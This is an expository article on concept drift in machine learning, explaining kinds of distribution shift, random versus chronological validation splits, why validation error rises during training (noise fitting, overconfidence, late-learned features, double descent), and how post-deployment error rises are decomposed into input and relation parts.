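# Concept drift and the bias-variance account of rising validation error

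## Training error, validation error and the kinds of drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a predictive model has to handle. After a model is fitted to past records, the process that produced them may change, for example because shoppers pick up new habits or a government closes restaurants. The model's errors then tend to grow. Overfitting is a better-known cause of poor predictions, in which a model follows its training data more closely than the pattern behind them. Both can appear as rising error, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

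### Predictors and their errors

A predictor is a function f that takes an input X and returns a guess at an output Y. In a model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand in a region, for example, X holds the weather forecast, the day of the week, the time of year and perhaps last week's consumption, and Y is the demand in megawatts. A loss function assigns a number to each error. For quantities like demand, the usual choice is squared error, (Y − f(X))², so an error of 200 megawatts has four times the loss of an error of 100. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common choice is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

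What the user of a forecast cares about is the expected error, the average loss over all the input-output pairs that the world might produce:

R(f) = E[ loss(Y, f(X)) ], where (X, Y) follows the distribution P(X,Y).

P(X,Y), the joint distribution, describes how often each combination of input and output occurs. Nobody knows it, so nobody can compute R(f) exactly. Training error is the average loss on the n examples that went into the fitting:

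training error = (1/n) × the sum of loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) over those n examples.

Training error is not a fair estimate of R(f), because the fitting procedure chose f to make that error small. The textbook chapter *Generalization*, from Dive into Deep Learning, compares the fitted model to a student who memorises last year's exam papers. The student's perfect score on those papers is very little evidence of how they would do on a new exam.

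Validation error is the same average taken over held-out examples, which were not used to fit the model. If the model is already fixed, estimating its expected error from these examples is just estimating a mean. But people also use validation error to make choices, such as when to stop training or which of twenty candidate models to keep, and after enough choices the selected model's score is partly due to luck. People therefore set aside a further portion, the test data, which should ideally be used only once. In practice, people don't always do this. Dive into Deep Learning states that the accuracies in its own experiments are really validation accuracies and that it uses no true test set.

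All of this assumes that the held-out examples come from the same P(X,Y) as the examples the model will be used on. Whether they do depends partly on how they are chosen.

### Random and chronological splits

A random split assigns records to the training, validation and test data regardless of date. A chronological split takes the validation and test data from later dates than the training data. With demand records from 2015 to 2019, a random split might put 14 March 2018 in the validation data and the days on either side of it in the training data, whereas a chronological split would train on 2015 to 2018 and validate on 2019. Only the chronological split resembles forecasting, in which a model predicts demand for dates after those in its training data.

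The choice between a random and a chronological split can change the result a good deal. In *RainCheck* (2026), a study of rainfall forecasts for Bangladesh, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) used only the weather station and the date as inputs. Its R², the share of the variance in rainfall that the forecasts account for, was 0.19 under a random split and 0.08 under a chronological one. Rain tends to fall on many stations on the same day, and a random split puts some of those stations' readings for that day into the training data, so the model can use the date to predict rainfall at the others. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) describes the same problem in readings taken once a second aboard a Canadian ship. Training and test scores stayed close for all six models under a random split, but diverged sharply for the models built from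 decision trees under a chronological one.

A model can have a lower error under a random split than under a split by time even without drift, because neighbouring records resemble each other and a random split puts some of them in both training and validation data. The gap between the two splits therefore combines this leakage with any real change, and its size depends on the dates chosen. For three models that predict clicks on advertisements, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports log losses of 0.393 to 0.399 under a random split and 0.414 to 0.419 on the nearest later day. Their AUC, the probability of ranking a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one, was about 0.014 lower on that later day. From a second starting date, the difference in AUC was below 0.001 for all three models.

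The split can also affect which model looks best. *TabReD* (2024) compared chronological and random splits of equal size on several tables of industrial data. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had a smaller lead on the chronological splits. Scores also generally varied more between random initialisations when the test data came from later dates.

A drawback of a chronological split is that it reserves the newest records, which are probably the most like future data, for validation instead of fitting. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compared ways of choosing validation data and found that a random choice performed about as well as the paper's own redesigned chronological split, though less stably. There are strong reasons to test on later data, but the best way to choose validation data is less settled.

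### What can change

The joint distribution factors into two parts:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X).

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is how often each output occurs for a given input. If P(X,Y) changes, at least one of these has changed.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the demand model was trained on years with only a few days above 35 degrees, and several hot summers follow. People use their air conditioners on a 36-degree day as they did before, but such days are now more common, and the model had little training data on them. If the model still learned the correct relation between temperature and demand at 36 degrees, the shift does no harm.

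Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same input now goes with a different output. The French lockdown of spring 2020 caused such a change in electricity demand almost overnight. A mild Tuesday had the same temperature and calendar position as in other years, but the offices were empty. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, report that models built on weather and calendar data did not capture the change and performed poorly from the start of the pandemic. The energy crisis of winter 2022–2023 brought another significant shift in French demand, which *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) treats as a structural break.

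Whether an event counts as concept shift depends on what the inputs include. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) adds a measure of how much people are moving about, which makes part of the lockdown's effect covariate shift. The relation between mobility, weather and demand may have held steady, but mobility took values that no past record contained, and forecasting under those conditions isn't obviously easier.

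Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same: the outputs change in frequency, and each output still produces the same kinds of input. This suits cases in which the output causes the input, as *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) explains with diseases and their symptoms. Demand forecasting runs the other way, since weather drives demand, so the example needs turning round. Suppose a control room has to infer from a transformer's temperature whether a district is under heavy load. The transformer runs warm on 80 per cent of heavy days and on 20 per cent of ordinary days. At first 10 per cent of days are heavy. A warm transformer then means heavy load with probability

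0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

After a factory opens, 40 per cent of days are heavy. The transformers have not changed, but the same calculation now gives 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73.

So P(Y|X) has changed, and so has P(X), because warm transformers now turn up on 44 per cent of days, up from 26. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives a medical example in which a cough becomes much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) state the general rule that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does. Label shift therefore involves at least one of these changes, and usually both. The exception is when the input completely determines the label. The conditions for label shift and covariate shift can then hold together, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution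 Shift* points out.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) sorts these cases differently, putting a change in class frequencies under "virtual drift", in which the model's decision boundary stays valid. The boundary doesn't stay valid in the transformer example, because if both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the best guess for a warm transformer changes from "ordinary" to "heavy". The paper also notes that accuracy and similar scores depend on class frequencies, so a monitor based on them can raise an alarm when only the mix of cases has changed. The advertising figures above show how large this effect can be. Log loss on the later day was about 5 per cent higher than under the random split. After dividing each score by the log loss of a constant forecast at that test set's own click rate, the difference is about 1.6 per cent.

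Drift also differs in timing. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another at a particular moment, as when a lockdown begins. In gradual drift, old and new patterns coexist while the new one spreads, as when one household after another swaps a gas boiler for a heat pump. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as with seasonal habits. Real cases can mix these types. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the electricity load of a building complex in central Melbourne shifted sharply in the first lockdown and then only partly returned to its earlier pattern.

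### What "concept drift" means

Authors use "concept drift" in two ways. Webb and colleagues use it for any change in P(X,Y), as do the reviews *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) and Khan and Sadaoui's *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026). Holzinger and Colletti's *Drift Happens* (2026) restricts it to changes in P(Y|X), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) also requires P(X) to stay fixed. Related terms are used inconsistently too. In *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) collected the competing names and found "concept shift" used both for a change in P(Y|X) and for any sudden drift.

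Here concept drift, or drift for short, means any change in P(X,Y) over time. Concept shift, also called real drift or correlation shift, means a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. Covariate shift, which some papers call diversity shift, has the definition given above.

The ambiguity probably comes from the term's history. In *Beyond incremental processing*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) gave the example of a barometer. A low reading only sometimes precedes rain, and for months after a volcanic eruption good indicators of rain may become poor ones. Their program, STAGGER, had to judge whether a failed prediction was noise or the beginning of a change. Their journal paper of the same year, *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, already lists "concept drift" among its key words. In the 1990s, Widmer and Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*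 traced drift to circumstances missing from the inputs. For example, "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. Meanwhile, theorists worked out how fast a target could change before a learner could no longer track it. In the classical sense, a "concept" was a set of objects, or equivalently a rule for sorting inputs into classes, so drift meant a change in the rule. Later authors redefined a concept as a whole probability distribution, so a change in P(X) alone also counted as drift.

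### Two curves

Error can rise along two different axes, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One chart plots error against training steps, which are small adjustments to the model's parameters meant to lower the training loss. The training and validation sets stay fixed, but each point on the chart belongs to a slightly different model. Training error falls. Validation error typically falls too at first, but it may later rise, for instance because the model has begun to fit noise.

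The other chart plots error against calendar time, after training has ended and the parameters are fixed. Each point shows the average error on data from a different period, such as January or February. Training error no longer changes, so "training error falls while validation error rises" cannot describe this chart. Grid operators' forecasts in April 2020 are an approximate example. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found them far too high compared with forecasts from April 2019. The operators' models were not strictly frozen, because they had spent a month adjusting their algorithms by hand, but the errors stayed large.

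Holzinger and Colletti lay out the calendar axis in a grid. They divide a dated collection into periods and, for each period i, train a model on everything up to the end of i. Entry (i, j) is that model's score on period j. One of their collections holds 37,921 American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, and the model predicts the sex recorded for each sitter. Where i equals j, the score comes from a held-out 30 per cent of the period's own pictures, which makes it the usual validation score. Later entries in the same row show how one finished model's score changes over calendar time, and comparing rows shows the effect of retraining. Every model trains for a preset number of passes through its data, so no score in a row depends on a decision about when to stop training.

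A chronological split involves both training steps and calendar time, which may be why people confuse the two. If a demand model trains on data up to 2018 and validates on 2019, drift between those years can keep validation error above training error. But the 2019 data is the same at step 100 and at step 100,000, so the drift between the two datasets stays fixed during training. Any rise in validation error from one step to a later one has to come from the changing parameters. Drift can still contribute to that rise, since a parameter change that suits the data up to 2018 may be wrong for 2019.

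In stream learning the axes coincide, because each point on the error curve reflects both an updated model and new data. The model predicts each new record, receives the correct answer and then updates itself. Researchers track the running error of those predictions, called prequential error. Bayram and colleagues describe the reasoning behind many drift detectors based on this error: if the distribution were stable, error should fall as examples accumulate, so a clear rise suggests that the learned relation is out of date.

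## Why validation error can rise while training error falls

*DeepBooTS* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats a rise in a time-series forecaster's validation error early in training, while its training error falls, as a sign of drift. Sometimes it is, but validation error can also rise when every record comes from one unchanging distribution, because the model has begun to fit noise or because its probabilities have become too extreme. Drift makes validation error rise only under a fairly specific condition.

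### Fitting noise

Write each training output as yᵢ = m(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where m(xᵢ) is the expected output at that input and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The fitted model predicts ŷᵢ. Now suppose someone measures the outputs again at exactly the same inputs and gets yᵢ* = m(xᵢ) + εᵢ*, with fresh noise. The difference between the new squared error and the old one is

(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)² − (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = (yᵢ*² − yᵢ²) − 2ŷᵢ(εᵢ* − εᵢ).

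On average the first bracket is zero, since yᵢ* and yᵢ have the same distribution. The fresh noise εᵢ* is independent of the prediction, so it also averages out. The old noise εᵢ is not independent of the prediction, because the fitting used it. That leaves 2Cov(εᵢ, ŷᵢ), and averaging over the n training points gives

optimism = (2/n) × the sum of Cov(εᵢ, ŷᵢ).

The statistician Bradley Efron introduced the term "optimism" in 1986 for the gap between training error and the error on new readings at the same points, according to *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021). If a reading that happens to be too high pulls up the model's prediction at that point, training error understates the error on a new reading there. Patil, Du and Tibshirani note that the formula for optimism holds for any fitting method in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized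 Machine Learning* (2024).

For least squares with p coefficients, the covariances sum to pσ², so the optimism is 2σ²p/n. With n = 100, p = 20 and σ² = 1, the optimism is 0.4. If the true relation is linear in the 20 features, the expected training error is 0.8 and the expected error on fresh outputs is 1.2, each 0.2 away from the noise variance.

Those are the errors once fitting is complete. To get a curve, suppose that gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero, that the 20 features are uncorrelated with equal variance in the sample, and that together they contribute 0.2 to the mean squared output. All the coefficients then approach their least-squares values at the same rate. When they have covered a fraction g of the way,

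training error = 0.8 + 0.4(1 − g)²

error on fresh outputs = 1 + 0.2(1 − g)² + 0.2g².

Training error and error on fresh outputs both start at 1.2. At g = 0.5, training error is 0.9 and error on fresh outputs is 1.1. At g = 1, they are 0.8 and 1.2. In the second formula, 0.2(1 − g)² comes from signal the model has not yet learned, and 0.2g² comes from noise it has fitted. Until g = 0.5, the signal term shrinks faster than the noise term grows. After that, the noise term grows faster than the signal term shrinks, so error on fresh outputs follows the textbook U-shaped curve even without drift.

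Validation data normally have new inputs as well as new outputs, and *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) identifies the assumption of identical inputs as the most important one to drop in realistic prediction problems. Dropping it makes little difference in the least-squares example. Patil and colleagues give the gap for new Gaussian inputs as σ²(p/n + p/(n − p − 1)), which comes to 0.45 instead of 0.40, so validation error would be about 1.25.

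For very flexible models, it can matter a great deal whether error is measured at the training inputs or at new ones. Any model that passes exactly through every training point has zero training error and an error of 2σ² on fresh outputs at the same inputs. But Patil and colleagues point out that some of these models come close to the best possible error, σ², on new inputs, while others vary wildly between the training points. Optimism therefore measures how far fitting noise has lowered training error, but it does not determine how high validation error will go.

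### Overconfidence

When a model predicts probabilities, its validation log loss can rise even though it makes no new mistakes. For example, a model might misclassify a validation case and give its true class a probability of 0.2. If more training lowers that probability to 0.01, the model is still wrong and accuracy does not change, but log loss on that case rises from −ln 0.2 = 1.61 to −ln 0.01 = 4.61.

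Gains on the cases the model gets right can be too small to make up for this. Suppose the model gets 95 cases in 100 right, and the probability it gives their true class rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The log loss on each of these cases falls by less than 0.1. If the other five all worsen as described, the average log loss rises from 0.18 to 0.24, while accuracy stays at 95 per cent.

Training encourages this. Once a model separates the classes in its training data, pushing the probabilities closer to 0 and 1 lowers training loss further, whether or not the extra confidence is justified on new data. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, analyse the effect by splitting the expected loss R(f) into two parts:

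refinement error = the minimum of R(h∘f) over all functions h

calibration error = R(f) − refinement error.

The function h relabels the model's outputs. For example, if predictions of 0.99 come true only 90 per cent of the time, the best h turns 0.99 into 0.90. Calibration error is the loss that the best h removes. Refinement error is the loss that remains, which depends on how well the outputs separate the classes.

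In their example, a neural network learned to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The two parts of the validation loss reached their minima at different epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and neither did so at the epoch when the total loss was lowest. Refinement error was still falling after the total loss had started to rise. The validation images came from the ordinary training set, so drift over time did not contribute to this result.

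A simple repair is temperature scaling, which multiplies the logarithms of all the predicted probabilities by one number, fitted on held-out data, and converts the results back to probabilities that sum to one. It can't change which class is ranked most probable, so accuracy stays the same. Berta and colleagues propose choosing the epoch by validation loss after temperature scaling. This generally lowered test loss in their image experiments and on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 rows, though results on smaller datasets were noisier. If a rise in validation loss disappears after temperature scaling, it came from the model's level of confidence and not from a decline in its ability to distinguish the classes.

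Language models may show the same thing on a larger scale. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained models repeatedly on a limited set of text and found that rising validation loss did not necessarily mean worse scores on benchmark tasks. They argue that overconfidence distorts the loss. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that, for a standard model that predicts each word fragment from those before it, validation loss began to rise at around 10,000 training steps, while accuracy on two benchmarks began to fall only at around 30,000.

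This is suggestive, but a benchmark is a different task from predicting the validation text, so the delay measures overconfidence only imperfectly. Ni and colleagues also took their validation text from a different web collection than most of their training text, so a difference in distribution could have contributed. Something other than overconfidence presumably went wrong after step 30,000, when accuracy fell too.

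### Features learned late

Under a chronological split, drift can make validation error rise during training only if the later training steps move the model towards patterns that held in the training period but no longer hold in the validation period.

An example with two features shows this happening with no noise and unlimited data. The features are independent, with variances of 1 and 0.1. In the training period y = x₁ + x₂, so the correct coefficients are (1,1). Later the second feature stops mattering and the correct coefficients are (1,0). The model starts at (0,0) and learns by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on half the mean squared error. For a feature with variance s, the coefficient w obeys

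dw/dt = s(1 − w), which gives w(t) = 1 − e^(−st).

The second coefficient therefore moves ten times more slowly than the first. Putting the coefficients into the squared error gives

training error = e^(−2t) + 0.1e^(−0.2t)

later error = e^(−2t) + 0.1(1 − e^(−0.1t))².

The last column of the table shows what happens if the first feature stops mattering instead, so that the later coefficients are (0,1).

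| Time | Training error | Later error, coefficients (1,0) | Later error, coefficients (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.009 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.0002 | 0.090 | 1.00 |

With later coefficients of (1,0), the error on later data falls by a factor of about a hundred as the model learns x₁, then rises tenfold as it learns x₂, which no longer affects the outcome. Variance is zero throughout because, with unlimited data and a fixed start, every training run produces the same model. There is also no noise, so the rise is entirely bias, meaning the gap between the average predictor and the truth in the later period. Error on held-out data from the training period would not rise, since with unlimited data it equals the training error.

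If the change affects x₁ instead, the later error rises almost from the start, and it would be best to hardly train at all. The timing of a rise may therefore be a clue to which features have changed. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, found a similar effect for the amount of data. Low-variance features take more examples to learn, so more data can make performance worse.

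Recent work has found similar curves in large models during fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on general data is trained further on a narrower task. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, fine-tuned language models on a card game in which the player combines four cards arithmetically to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the shifted test. For a model from the LLaMA family, accuracy under the changed rule rose until about the 140th checkpoint and then declined. Meanwhile, under the original rule, training loss and test loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising.

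That pattern rules out fitting noise as the main cause, because it should have worsened performance on the test under the original rule. Overconfidence alone doesn't change accuracy, so it can't explain the decline either. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes the same divergence. Accuracy on the shifted task peaked early, in one case about a fifth of the way through training, and loss on that task ended above its starting value.

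Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a broader collection of reasoning problems. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the average over six benchmarks outside the training task fell from 55.26 at its best checkpoint to 51.11 at the end, while the average on mathematical problems like those in training rose from 59.68 to 62.47. About two-thirds of the fall came from two benchmarks, one on following instructions and one on truthfulness, and scores on the other four fell by 1 to 4.4 points. Picking the best checkpoint after seeing the scores exaggerates the fall somewhat, since the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck.

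Experiments with images give a similar but less regular result. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) used photographs of 200 bird species to fine-tune models that match pictures with text. They then tested whether the models could match birds from other classes to descriptions that left out the name. With one training method, scores on this test peaked at around epoch 20, while naming of the training species peaked at epoch 60. With a simpler method, the score on the unfamiliar birds rose from about 13.9 to a peak somewhere between 15.6 and 17.7, then lost nearly all of that gain by the epoch that was best for naming. An early peak was common but not universal, since with other combinations of method and dataset the test scores peaked at the same time as naming or later.

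In all three studies the researchers chose the shift, and none of the shifts is a change over time. The studies show that later training can reduce performance on a second distribution while improving it on the first, as the drift explanation requires. They don't show that the added error is all bias, as it is in the two-feature example. Testing that would require repeating the fine-tuning many times and measuring how much the predictions vary between runs.

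### When the rise reverses

Sometimes validation error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Researchers usually produce it by giving some training examples wrong labels, and in an experiment in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) it disappeared when the labels were correct.

One explanation is that a model learns different features at different speeds. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) places the peak in validation error when the model is overfitting the features it learns quickly and has not yet learned the slower ones. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) describes the error curve in this account as the sum of overlapping U-shaped curves, one for each group of features.

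The least-squares example needs only a small addition to show this. Keep the 20 features and add five more with a far smaller variance, so that the model learns them much later. Suppose they contribute 0.3 to the mean squared output. Fitting five more coefficients to 100 points costs 5/100 = 0.05 in fitted noise. The error on fresh outputs then goes through four stages:

- It starts at 1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.5.
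- When the fast coefficients are halfway to their least-squares values, it is down to 1.4.
- When they arrive, the noise they have fitted brings it back to 1.5.
- When the slow coefficients arrive too, the 0.3 of missing signal gives way to 0.05 of fitted noise, and the error ends at 1.25.

Training error falls the whole way, from 1.5 to 0.75. Anyone who stopped at the first minimum would have missed a better model.

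Doubling the noise variance to 2 changes that conclusion. The error falls from 2.5 to 2.43, rises to 2.7 and falls back to 2.5, so the first minimum is the lowest point even though the curve still descends twice. Stephenson (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, found two noise thresholds in a solvable model and saw similar behaviour in deep networks. There is no double descent below the lower threshold, and early stopping remains worthwhile above the higher one. Removing the slow features from the input also eliminated double descent but made the model's predictions worse, while changing the training dynamics eliminated it without making them worse.

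A different explanation attributes the second descent to the model's capacity exceeding the number of training examples. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* rejects this explanation for a second descent over training time, arguing that the effect depends on the speeds of learning rather than the degree of overparameterisation. The example above supports this argument to the extent that it produces the effect with only 25 coefficients for 100 data points.

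Drift can also make validation error rise and then fall, so a reversal doesn't prove that the rise came from noise. In the last column of the drift table, the later error climbs to about 1.025 at time 6 before settling at 1.00, because the model first learns the feature that no longer matters and then the one that still does. The fall is tiny, but it would be larger if the feature learned second carried more of the signal.

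### Early stopping when the data drift

Early stopping keeps the parameters from the training step with the lowest validation error. This is a sensible way to limit fitting to noise if validation and future data share a distribution. Under drift, the best step depends on which period the evaluation data comes from.

In the two-feature example, someone who validates on data from the training period never sees a reason to stop training, and the model's error after the change approaches 0.1. Someone who validates on data from after the change stops near time 3 with an error of 0.009, which is excellent if the change lasts. However, no stopping rule based on a single period can determine whether it will last. If the old relation returns in the following period, as it might after a lockdown, the model stopped at time 3 has an error of 0.057, compared with 0.0002 for one trained until time 30.

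*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye) measured how much the choice of validation period matters on the eight industrial datasets of the TabReD collection. With the training and test data fixed, performance was on average 0.59 per cent better when the time gap between training and validation data was closer to the gap between training and test data. With the validation and test data fixed, moving the training data closer to the test period improved performance by 1.62 per cent, nearly three times as much.

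These two aims conflict in an ordinary chronological split, which uses the newest records for validation. Cai and Ye instead validate on records from before the training period and train right up to the present. This assumes that drift over a given length of time is about as large backwards as forwards. Distances between the input distributions at different dates suggested that this was roughly true of their data, but it would be a poor assumption for an abrupt, one-off change. Compared with the ordinary chronological split, their method improved average performance by 2.18 per cent, almost exactly as much as a random split did. It increased the spread of scores between runs by 17 per cent, while the random split increased it by 154 per cent.

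In the fine-tuning studies, evaluating on the original task would not have identified the best training step for the shifted task. Jin and colleagues remark that losses on the original task give little hint of where performance on the shifted task peaks. They found the peak by testing on the shifted task itself, but a forecaster can't test on next year's data.

### Comparing a random and a chronological split

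One can find out which cause is at work by training the same model on a random split and on a chronological split, then comparing the two validation curves. Both training sets must have the same number of records, because a smaller training set by itself makes the model fit more noise. *TabReD* provides a template for this test. It uses three chronological splits from a window that slides along the data, three shuffled splits with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes, and 15 random initialisations of each model. Its published comparison covers final scores, but the same runs could supply validation curves.

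If validation error rises under both the random and chronological splits, the model is probably fitting noise or becoming overconfident, and temperature scaling can help distinguish the two. If it rises only under the chronological split, drift is the most likely cause. If the chronological curve lies above the random one but keeps falling, drift may be increasing the error, but further training isn't making it worse.

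In the two-feature example, the shapes of the validation curves reveal the drift, but their heights can mislead. Suppose that four-fifths of the records come from before the change and one-fifth from after it. A chronological split trains on the old records and validates on the new ones, which gives the errors of 1.0, 0.009 and 0.090 already calculated for times 0, 3 and 30. A random split puts the same mixture into both sets, so the model's second coefficient moves toward 0.8, a compromise between 1 and 0, and its validation error is 1.08, 0.054 and 0.016 at those times. At time 3 the chronological split has a much lower error despite the drift, but its error later rises while the random split's error continues to fall.

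Leakage is one way that comparing random and chronological splits can go wrong, as in the rainfall forecasts for Bangladesh. If neighbouring records share their noise, fitting that noise improves predictions for their neighbours in the validation set of a random split. Validation error then keeps falling under the random split but rises under the chronological one, even though the rise comes from fitting noise rather than from drift. Shuffling whole weeks instead of single records removes much of this problem.

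Drift can also amplify a rise in validation loss caused by overconfidence. In the earlier example, with 95 per cent accuracy, growing confidence added 0.06 to the average log loss. If accuracy in the later period is 90 per cent, the same growth in confidence adds 0.21. The chronological curve then climbs much more steeply, even though the model's accuracy in the later period has not changed during training. Comparing the curves again after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted separately on each validation set, guards against misreading this steeper climb.

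A variant uses one training run and two validation sets, one held out from the training period and one from later dates. Both error curves come from the same parameters at every step, so any difference between them is due to the data. *Drift Happens* uses held-out samples from the training periods as the baseline for measuring decline over calendar time. Jin and colleagues make a similar comparison over training steps by testing each checkpoint under both the old and the new card rules.

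## How error changes after deployment, and how its causes are told apart

A deployed model's error usually grows as the data change. Vela and colleagues tested 128 combinations of model and dataset and found that performance declined over time in 91 per cent of them. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which reports this result, warns that the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade. On Wild-Time, a benchmark from 2022, performance fell by roughly 20 per cent when models classified scientific papers from later years. More recent studies compare different kinds of model and investigate why the error grew.

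### How fast different models decay

Holzinger and Colletti filled in their grid of training cutoffs and test periods for three collections: the school portraits, 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and abstracts of scientific papers from 2000 to 2025. The models predict the star ratings of the reviews and sort the abstracts into seven subject areas. Holzinger and Colletti measure decay as the average score on held-out data from the last period in the training data, minus the average score on all later periods.

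On the portraits, convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in an image, did best within the training period. The two larger ones scored about 93 per cent there and lost almost 14 points on later years. A small plain network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours fell less, from about 69 to 62 per cent. The study also used frozen pretrained encoders, which are networks already trained on large general image collections, with only a small final layer fitted to the portraits. These scored between 66 and 80 per cent within the training period and lost 8 to 10 points on later years.

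Holzinger and Colletti attribute the decline to details such as hairstyles, which best separate the sexes in a given period but also change the most. This resembles the earlier two-feature example, in which a model learned a feature that later stopped mattering. But they did not isolate which details caused the decline. The size of the decline also depended on the network's size as well as its design, with the smallest plain network losing 7.1 points and the largest losing 12.2.

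These results are a weak reason to prefer the steadier models. The larger convolutional networks still had the highest accuracy on later years, at 78 to 79 per cent, while the frozen encoders scored between 58 and 71 per cent. Weaker models also have less accuracy to lose, because guessing already gives 50 per cent. The largest convolutional network lost about 32 per cent of its margin over guessing, while DINOv3-S, the frozen encoder that lost the fewest percentage points, lost half of its margin. Only one of the nine encoders lost a smaller share than the convolutional network.

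The averages also mix the effect of age with the effect of small training sets. Each cutoff contributes one held-out score, but it contributes a later score for every year that follows. About three-quarters of the later scores therefore come from the earlier half of the cutoffs, when the models had fewer portraits to learn from. Looking at single cutoffs gives a rather different picture:

| Last training year | Convolutional: later accuracy | Convolutional: points lost | Frozen encoders: later accuracy | Frozen encoders: points lost |
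|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 80.3 | 16.7 | 67.2 | 21.4 |
| 1978 | 87.1 | −5.3 | 70.6 | −4.4 |
| 2012 | 96.4 | −6.4 | 85.4 | −6.1 |

With training data up to 1944, performance fell more for the frozen encoders than for the convolutional networks. With data up to 1978, both groups did better on later portraits than on those of 1978. A fixed model can't improve over time, so the later portraits must have been easier.

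Results on the text collections are also mixed. On the reviews, DeBERTa-v3, a frozen encoder, decayed the least of any model, with its squared error rising from 0.806 to 0.849. A small transformer trained on the reviews decayed twice as much but still ended with a lower error, 0.776. On the scientific abstracts, DeBERTa-v3 was among the models that decayed most, losing 6.5 points of AUC, while the networks trained on the abstracts lost about 3.

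Lending provides a longer record of a single task. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used 1.35 million loans to test a model that predicts default. From 2010 to 2018, the model's AUC averaged 0.608 when it was trained only on loans issued before 2010, and 0.661 when it was retrained every year. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the fixed model's improvement over guessing was about two-thirds of the retrained model's. Some of the gap may be due to the number of training loans rather than their age.

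Studies of models in live use are harder to interpret. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest but statistically significant fall in AUC for a model that runs inside a hospital's record system and predicts deaths after surgery. The original model covered inpatients and outpatients, but the live test covered only inpatients. Outpatients presumably have a low risk of dying, and a model gains AUC by ranking them below the patients who die. Leaving them out could lower the AUC even if the model predicted each inpatient's risk as well as before.

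### Changed inputs or a changed relation

To separate these causes, write r_old(x) for the fixed model's average loss at input x under the old relation between input and output, and r_new(x) for its average loss there under the new one. If p_old(x) and p_new(x) are the frequencies of each input in the two periods, then

old error = the sum over x of p_old(x) × r_old(x)

new error = the sum over x of p_new(x) × r_new(x).

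Now consider a mixed case with the new inputs and the old relation, whose error is the sum of p_new(x) × r_old(x). Adding this to the difference between the two errors and subtracting it again gives

rise in error = sum of [p_new(x) − p_old(x)] × r_old(x) + sum of p_new(x) × [r_new(x) − r_old(x)].

The first sum, the input part, is the rise in error caused by a different mix of cases. The second, the relation part, is the rise caused by different outcomes for the same inputs. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from this identity, which holds exactly for any loss function.

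Suppose a model has an error of 5 per cent on easy cases and 20 per cent on hard ones. At first 20 per cent of cases are hard, so the total error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 per cent. The share of hard cases then grows to 50 per cent, which raises the total to 12.5 per cent. Finally, the relation between inputs and labels changes among the hard cases, and the error on them rises from 20 to 30 per cent, which brings the total to 17.5 per cent. Of the 9.5-point rise, 4.5 points come from the change in inputs and 5 from the change in the relation.

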